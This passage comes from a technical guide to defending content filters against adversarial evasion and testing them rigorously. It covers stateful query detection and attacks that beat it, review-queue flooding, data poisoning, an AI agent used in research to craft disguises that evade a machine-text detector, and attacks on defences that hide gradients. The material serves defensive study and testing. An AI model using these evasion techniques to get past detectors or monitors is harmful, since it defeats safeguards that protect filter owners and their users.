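Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the classifier agreed less on how to rank attacks by harmfulness than two separate classifiers did, even though the probe and the classifier had learned from the same kind of data. Together they stopped more attacks than a pair of classifiers that used more compute. In the GradEscape experiments, by contrast, combining three detectors trained on the same texts helped little. The probe may add more because it uses the guarded model's internal calculations instead of processing the text separately.

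### Making it harder to test disguises

An attacker who learns by sending test messages, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer did, needs many answers from the filter. The owner can limit queries per account, return the class instead of the score, delay any visible reaction, and look for series of similar submissions.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that looks for similar images submitted to a classifier. A neural network converts each image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists, and the detector stores the lists for each account's recent queries. For each new image, it averages the distance to the 50 most similar stored images and raises an alarm if the average is too small. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger an alarm. The classifier's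 owner can ban the account immediately or after a random number of further queries, to hide which query triggered the alarm.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they triggered many alarms:

| Attack | Average queries | Average alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 |

Both attacks triggered an alarm about every 51 queries, almost as soon as the program had 50 images to compare. If every alarm ends in a ban, each account is limited to about 50 similar queries, and the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered image. A more efficient attacker would need far fewer. If the limit worked equally well for web pages, the contest team that needed only 320 queries would have needed about seven accounts.

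An attacker can defeat this method by spreading queries over many accounts, if accounts are cheap. Keeping one query history for all accounts solves that problem, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that such defences had cut the success of known attacks to as low as 0%. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that adapt to the defence, which raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against four such systems. The attacker could learn from refusals what the system counted as similar. The attacks still succeeded at a high rate after Feng and colleagues changed the defences in several ways.

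Comparing submissions also causes false alarms. Still images from one security camera all look alike, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out, and so do copies of a newsletter. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises comparing queries one pair at a time for this reason. A shared history can also let an outsider find out what other users have submitted, according to *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023). For example, someone could submit a confidential letter and learn from the refusal that another user had already sent it.

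A defender can also make failed attempts more expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, calculate an attacker's cost as

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries and $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ those the classifier labels harmful. A flagged query costs far more because it can lead to a ban. In existing attacks on image classifiers, half or more of the queries were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues designed variants with 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but some of these needed hundreds of times as many unflagged ones. An owner should therefore set a strict limit on flagged queries and a looser one on all queries, since an attacker who avoids one limit is likely to hit the other.

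Hiding the reaction can harm honest users. Another entry in lyra's screenshots mentions a "shadowban", which hides a user's posts from everyone else without telling the user. A spammer may waste days on such an account, but someone banned by mistake won't know there is anything to appeal. None of these limits affects attackers who develop their disguises offline, for instance on a substitute model.

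### Spending reviewers' time

People can judge many messages that a classifier can't, but only a small share of the traffic. Let $p$ be the probability that a message is harmful, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of letting a harmful one through and $C_{\text{fp}}$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Without a reviewer, the filter should choose the decision with the lower expected cost. A reviewer who always decides correctly saves that cost, which is

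$$\min\{\,p\,C_{\text{miss}},\ (1-p)\,C_{\text{fp}}\,\}$$

The saving is greatest at $p=C_{\text{fp}}/(C_{\text{fp}}+C_{\text{miss}})$. If losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as receiving a spam message, as Graham estimated, reviewers should concentrate on messages with about a 91% probability of being spam. If missing a phishing message is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, they should concentrate on messages with about a 9% probability of being phishing. This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, which the owner can check by comparing each score with the fraction of messages at that score that turn out to be harmful.

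Reviewers should also get a random sample of messages with low scores, because a good disguise gives a harmful message a low score. Checking the sample takes a lot of reviewer time for each harmful message found, since at the invented provider's higher threshold only about two in every 1,000 messages that pass are harmful. Reviewers can find more by checking more messages from new senders, but the owner then has to correct for this when estimating the miss rate.

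Reviewers often have to label training data too. *QUEST* (2021) describes how Facebook forecasts staffing needs and divides reviewers' time between enforcing the rules and labelling examples for its models. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) considers a setting where reviewers' capacity changes over time and a congested queue delays the labels the classifier learns from. Its algorithm weighs that delay against errors on posts that nobody reviews.

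An attacker can overload the review queue on purpose. Suppose 20 reviewers can each decide 400 messages a day, 8,000 in total, and normally receive 7,000. If an attacker adds 5,000 messages a day with scores in the review range, the backlog grows by 4,000 a day. After three days it contains 12,000 messages, a day and a half of work. The system can then deliver messages that have waited too long, which lets the attacker's messages through, or keep holding them, which delays honest mail.

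The owner should choose between these outcomes for each kind of harm before an attack. Holding a suspected phishing message for a day may be acceptable, while holding a suspected advertisement probably isn't. The owner can also make flooding harder by grouping near-identical messages, so that one decision covers hundreds, and by limiting each sender's share of the queue.

### Retraining and its delay

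Retraining on recent messages lets a classifier learn new disguises, but only those that somebody has found. If the new training data consist only of messages that the old filter caught, they contain none of the messages it missed. Users' reports and the random sample from human review help by supplying some of the missed messages.

Collecting and labelling examples also takes time. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, on research abstracts by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released on 5 March 2026. Pangram identified 34% of them as wholly or partly machine-written, although it was nearly perfect on older models. A new version in May was much better at detecting GPT-5.4. At the time of the first test, the company had reported a 99.5% detection rate for GPT-5.4. Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or their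 unusual prompt and data might explain the difference.

Frequent retraining shortens this delay but gives attackers more chances to poison the data. In Barreno's experiments, attackers needed only a small share of the training messages to do this. Limiting the number of training examples from any one sender makes that share harder to reach. The owner should also keep a fixed set of verified messages, test each new version on it, and go back to the old version if the new one does worse.

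### Adapting to unlabelled traffic

Test-time adaptation avoids the wait for labels by adjusting the classifier to the unlabelled inputs it receives in operation. Ren and colleagues use the fact that many machine-written texts share a style, even if a single text is hard to recognise. Their method needs known human texts and a batch of current texts of unknown origin:

1. The program trains a classifier to tell the known human texts from the batch.
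2. It estimates the share of human texts in the batch.
3. It sets aside that share of the batch, taking the texts that look most human, and treats the rest as machine-written.
4. It trains the classifier again and repeats the process.

This works in theory because a classifier that accepts all human writing must also accept the human texts in the batch. If these make up a share $\lambda_H$ of the batch, and machine-written texts, disguised or not, make up the other $1-\lambda_H$, the share of the batch that it accepts is

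$$\lambda_H+(1-\lambda_H)\,m$$

where $m$ is the miss rate on machine-written text. Making this share as small as possible, while still accepting all known human texts, brings $m$ to zero if a classifier in the chosen family can separate the two kinds of text perfectly.

To test the method, Ren and colleagues had an AI agent develop instructions for rewriting abstracts so that they would pass Pangram. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% to 27.0%, while the adapted classifier detected 93.3% of the disguised text. Zewe's MIT News article calls the 93.3% figure accuracy, but it is a detection rate for disguised machine-written text, as is the 27.0%.

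The figures measure the same thing under different conditions. Pangram judged whole abstracts, while the adapted classifier judged single sentences. The agent had designed the disguise to evade Pangram, and the adapted classifier had trained on unlabelled text with the same disguise. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of human texts not flagged. Given Pangram's detection rate, its balanced accuracy of 63.5% implies that it wrongly flagged almost no human abstracts.

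A fairer comparison comes from the last of three rounds in which the agent attacked the researchers' own detectors. An ordinary classifier, retrained on labelled disguises from earlier rounds, found 49.2% of the newly disguised sentences, while the adapted classifier, based on the same small language model, found 99%. Their balanced accuracies imply that both wrongly flagged roughly one human sentence in ten. Adaptation therefore seems to offer a real advantage, but few teachers or publishers could accept that many false positives.

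Adaptation can also help when harmless text changes over time. A fixed classifier trained on abstracts from 2010 wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from that year and 27% of those from 2020. With adaptation, the rate stayed near 10%. For this test, the researchers reversed the method to start from known machine-written texts, which made it worse at detecting machine writing.

The method depends on having many disguised texts with a common style, so it should suit bulk spam better than a single phishing message written for one finance director. The owner also has to collect a batch before the classifier can adapt, so the first disguised messages may get through. The program may also treat new kinds of harmless mail, such as a new notice from a tax office, as harmful because they differ from known harmless messages.

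Ren and colleagues warn that attackers may also be able to poison the classifier. For example, an attacker could send many messages written like a company's newsletters to make the filter block the real ones. A mail provider that tries the method should compare the adapted classifier with the old one on verified messages before letting it block any mail.

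## Testing the defended system

Testing a new version of a filter on a fixed set of verified messages can show that it has become worse at handling known mail, but gives little idea of how it will perform against someone who studies it and looks for a way past it. Measuring that requires an adaptive test, in which the tester attacks the filter with full knowledge of its defences. Researchers came to insist on such tests after many defences were published with good results and failed soon afterwards.

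### Why a fixed list of disguises misleads

Developers often test a filter on a fixed set of messages disguised with known techniques, such as homoglyphs, synonyms and hidden text. These are disguises that worked against earlier filters. Developers also fix the weaknesses the test exposes, so after a few rounds a good score may mean only that the filter handles the disguises in the set.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that existing attack programs were tuned against earlier defences, so they may fail against a new one only because they need a small adjustment. Random testing doesn't help much either, because it rarely hits the unusual inputs that an attacker searches for deliberately.

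Some tests assume an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of test a bare minimum. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) runs it on five malware defences and cautions that passing it does not guarantee resistance to an attacker who knows about the defence.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

If a defence makes the gradient useless, attacks that follow the gradient fail and the classifier appears robust. But the altered inputs that would fool it still exist, and another kind of search may find them.

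Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers had argued that their defences withstood white-box attackers who could change each image only slightly. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially under the developers' own threat models.

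The defences hid the gradient in different ways. Some included a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others altered each image at random, so the gradient changed from one run to the next. A third group repeated a calculation so many times that the gradient vanished or became enormous.

The remedy for a cleaning step is simple. If the step $g$ changes the image only a little, so that $g(x)\approx x$, the attacker runs it as normal but ignores it when calculating the direction:

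$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The result is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. For random alterations, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs. These are some of the results, with the same limit on pixel changes throughout:

| Defence | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
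| Coding each pixel's brightness as a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Resizing and padding images at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The defence in the second row did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy. Its developers already had evidence of a problem. Images designed to fool a different model had reduced the defence's accuracy to 67%, while their own attack had reduced it only to 80%, even though that attack had full access to the defence and should have done at least as well. The developers of the random resizing had dismissed an attack over a larger number of random choices as "computationally impossible".

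The two defences that did not hide the gradient were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below what the defences' developers had claimed.

Text filters can hide the gradient by accident, because normalisation, spelling correction and rewriting all change text in discrete steps. Meng and colleagues' argument for rewriting every text is much the same as the one behind several of the broken image defences, so a tester should try to work around the rewriting step before anyone accepts the argument.

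### Defences that failed despite adaptive tests

The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen of the newer defences, chosen from three leading conferences. They circumvented all thirteen, although almost all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Most of the defences added no robustness.

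The successful attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so their result of thirteen failures out of thirteen can't be used to estimate how often defences fail. They did report on every defence they picked, so they left out none that resisted. Neither of these studies tested spam filters, so their counts can't be applied to spam filters, but the same testing mistakes could happen with any classifier.

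Flawed testing of defences has also continued. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a newer image defence had very little robustness, and again mainly blamed the way developers test. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that add a dummy class to the classifier. Standard attack programs push the image into this class and count that as a success, although it does the defender no harm. They then stop looking for a change that would do harm, so the defence seems much stronger than it is.

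Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but that may change as language models improve. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether these models can break published image defences on their own, which its developers considered hard but not intractable.

### Running the test

The owner should begin with a claim that a test could refute. For the invented company's phishing filter, the claim might be that, at a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless messages, the filter catches at least 90% of phishing messages from an attacker who knows how it works. The owner then freezes everything that affects the decision, including the normalisation steps, the model, the threshold and the rule for combining layers. If the developers later repair a weakness or retrain the model, the tester has to attack the new version. *More Is Never Less* (2026) repeats its attacks on malware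 detectors every month because each update can alter their robustness.

The tester gets the code, the model and the documentation. Carlini and colleagues allow the owner to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by sending queries. New random choices that the filter makes for each message meet both conditions. A secret list of blocked phrases doesn't, since attackers can discover the phrases by trial and error.

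Next, the tester attacks each step of the pipeline, looking for weaknesses such as a look-alike character missing from the normalisation table or an input limit that cuts off the incriminating part of a message. In a cascade, the tester looks for harmful messages that the first stage passes without sending them to the second. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a complex defence often depends on only one or two of its parts, and switching parts off one at a time helps to find them. The final score must still come from testing the whole pipeline.

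A search that finds nothing may be broken. One check is to run it on the filter with its defences switched off, where it should succeed easily. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a stricter check, planting weaknesses to see whether the search finds them. For example, a tester could make a copy of the filter that passes any message containing two particular everyday words. If the search finds this loophole for only 30 of 50 messages, it probably misses many real loopholes too.

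The tester should use several search methods that work differently, since two nearly identical programs add little. One can follow the gradient or the score, another can use only the filter's pass-or-block output, and a third can develop disguises on a substitute model. The tester should also try random changes and rewriting by hand.

The results should be combined for each item. Let $e_{ia}=1$ if method $a$ gets item $i$ past the filter with its meaning intact, and 0 otherwise. The share of the $n$ items that at least one method gets through is

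$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a} e_{ia}$$

Suppose two methods each succeed on 20 of 100 items. If they succeed on the same 20, the combined rate is 20%, and if they have none in common, it is 40%. Reporting the methods separately would give 20% for each, whether or not they overlap.

The tester raises two budgets, and the attack's success rate should respond differently to each. The first is search effort, such as the number of steps or queries. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling it until success stops rising. In their experience, white-box attacks on images usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks often take over 100,000 queries. The second budget is the amount of change allowed in each message. As this grows, success should approach 100%, because with unlimited changes the attacker could replace the phishing message with a harmless newsletter. A phisher would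 have no use for the newsletter, but a success rate near 100% confirms that the test works.

Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, but the owner of a live filter can enforce a limit on queries to some extent. The tester can plot the attack's success rate against the number of queries, mark the threat model's limit on the curve, and continue beyond it to show what would happen if the limit failed.

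### Disguises that the developers have not seen

The tester should hold back whole kinds of disguise from the developers, as well as individual messages, because messages that use the same disguises as the training data don't show how the system handles new ones. Kang, Sun and colleagues found in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) that existing image defences gave little protection against types of attack absent from their training.

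The same happens with text. In *Modeling the Attack*, Sai Teja and Yadagiri (2025) tested an adversarially trained detector of machine-written text. It withstood superficial noise, but under semantic attacks it caught only 48.8% of machine-written texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Their own detector, which also measures how far a text differs from its normalised form, caught 82.6%. An attacker who knew about that measurement might lower this figure.

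A tester could therefore give the developers examples of misspellings and homoglyphs but withhold paraphrases and one unusual way of hiding text. Once the developers learn the results, they can train on the withheld kinds too, so the next test needs new ones.

The test also needs harmless messages that resemble disguised ones, such as Persian text with joining characters, legitimate loan offers or posts by people reporting abuse. Otherwise a filter can score well by flagging anything unusual. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tests nine detectors on two collections of texts, applying the same disguises to human-written and machine-written text. Some detectors seemed to improve when invisible characters were only in the machine-written texts. When the characters were in both, detectors flagged up to 98% of the human documents, so they had been reacting to the characters rather than the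 writing.

Real look-alikes give a better estimate of the false-positive rate in operation, but artificially disguised harmless text is still useful because it shows what the classifier has learned to recognise.

### An audit of 500 harmful items

Suppose a tester audits the invented company's filter with 500 phishing messages. The filter's threshold is fixed in advance so that it flags 0.1% of harmless mail. The tester runs the messages unaltered, then with a fixed list of disguises, and finally in an adaptive test that uses several search methods to look for a disguise for each message. Human judges then compare each altered message that got past the filter with its original. Messages that pass unaltered also count as passing in the later tests, since an attacker can send them as they are.

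| Stage | Messages that pass | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15 | 3% |
| Fixed list of disguises | 40 | 8% |
| Adaptive test, before the judges' check | 190 | 38% |
| Adaptive test, meaning intact | 130 | 26% |

The judges found that 60 of the 190 messages had lost their meaning, which leaves 130. The main figure to report is therefore 26%, with the 3% beside it. The 8% measures only how the filter handles disguises already on a list, and the 38% includes the 60 messages that would no longer deceive anyone.

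The attack success rate is $(130-15)/(500-15)$, or about 24%. If two filters are each attacked only on the messages they caught, they are tested on different messages. Li and colleagues therefore attack only samples that every detector in the comparison catches before alteration. This is fair but leaves out the more difficult samples, so testers should also report each filter's overall false-negative rate.

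The 26% is a lower limit on what a fully successful search would find among these 500 messages, because the search may have missed some disguises. It may also have stopped too early on the 60 messages whose disguised versions the judges rejected, since search programs often stop after finding one version that passes the classifier. The tester should resume the search for those messages and exclude the rejected versions. If 20 of them turn out to have a valid disguise, the figure rises to 150 messages, or 30%. If the 500 messages are a random sample, the 26% also has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way.

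The figure does not predict how much phishing gets through on an ordinary day. If a tenth of attackers worked as hard as the tester and the rest sent undisguised messages, the filter would miss about 5% ($0.1\times0.26+0.9\times0.03$). But if a determined attacker targets one company and prepares ten unrelated phishing messages, each with a 26% chance of having a disguise that works, the chance of finding at least one working disguise is 95%.

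### Warning signs

Some patterns suggest that the attack failed and that the defence may not deserve the credit:

- A larger budget does not help the attacker. Success should level off with more search effort, but if it stays low however much of the message the attacker may change, the search is probably faulty.
- Random changes beat a guided search. The guidance must then be pointing the wrong way, often because of a hidden gradient.
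- An attacker with less knowledge does better than one with full access.
- Only the developers' own attacks were tried, particularly the ones they had used in training.

Athalye and colleagues list five such signs, including the first three here. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not rely on hidden gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that some defences hide the gradient without showing the signs. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer six indicators that a program can check while the attack runs, and test them on more than 15 models. These indicators help find faults in an attack, but an attack that passes them may still be too weak.

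Carlini and colleagues also say that some useless defences would satisfy every item on their own checklist, and that some of the strongest known defences do not.

### Is the problem getting harder?

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the field may spend another decade without meaningful progress. Even "toy" problems, such as resisting tiny changes to an image, remain largely unsolved after ten years. Research has moved to large language models, and they argue that problems there are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Researchers often can't say exactly what counts as a successful attack or set limits on what an attacker may submit, and companies change their models without notice.

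Rando and colleagues also discuss objections to this view. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. Another is that several layers of safeguards might make failures rare enough, even without a guarantee. They accept that layers protect users, but reply that complex and secret systems are difficult to test rigorously. They also concede that newer language models are generally harder to attack, but maintain that worst-case security has barely improved.

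Two members of this group, Carlini and Tramèr, also led some of the re-tests described above, so the paper is not an independent confirmation of them. Its pessimistic conclusions apply only partly to a spam or phishing filter. As an example of an early, well-defined problem, Rando and colleagues give spam that passes as safe, because anyone can check whether the filter blocked the message. But people must still judge whether the message kept its meaning, and a real spammer may rewrite all of it. Freezing the filter and giving the tester full access would remove the problems of silent changes and secrecy.

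In a NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues similarly conclude that stronger attacks have defeated many proposed defences against evasion. They name three classes that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. All three involve trade-offs between robustness and accuracy and need extra computation. Formal verification is also difficult to apply to large networks. They say that building a model that resists evasion and stays accurate "remains an open problem".

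Vassilev and colleagues describe the design of mitigations as ad hoc and fallible, since many tasks have no method with proven security. Adding a detector for altered inputs does not avoid the difficulty, because theoretical work has shown that detecting them is as hard as classifying them correctly. Without reliable benchmarks, results from different papers often can't be compared. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before deployment, because it can close off many routes of attack and make attacks too difficult for some attackers. They add that high-stakes uses may need measures beyond testing.

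### What a test report must state

A reader needs enough detail to judge the result and repeat the test. The report should state:

- the exact version of the filter, its threshold, and the false-positive rates on ordinary harmless messages and on look-alikes;
- the threat model, including what the tester knew and what the owner kept secret;
- how many harmful items the tester used and how they were chosen;
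- the false-negative rates before alteration and under the adaptive test, with the attack success rate;
- every search method with its settings, queries and working time, and the curves of success against both budgets;
- which kinds of disguise the developers had not seen;
- who judged the meaning, and how many altered items they rejected;
- who ran the test, and which attacks nobody tried.

Carlini and colleagues also want developers to publish their code and trained models. When Athalye's team re-tested the ICLR defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. The owner of a filter in use may not want to publish it, because that would help attackers, but can give an outside tester confidential access. Re-tests of earlier defences are rare. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper that re-examined them for every ten that proposed new ones.
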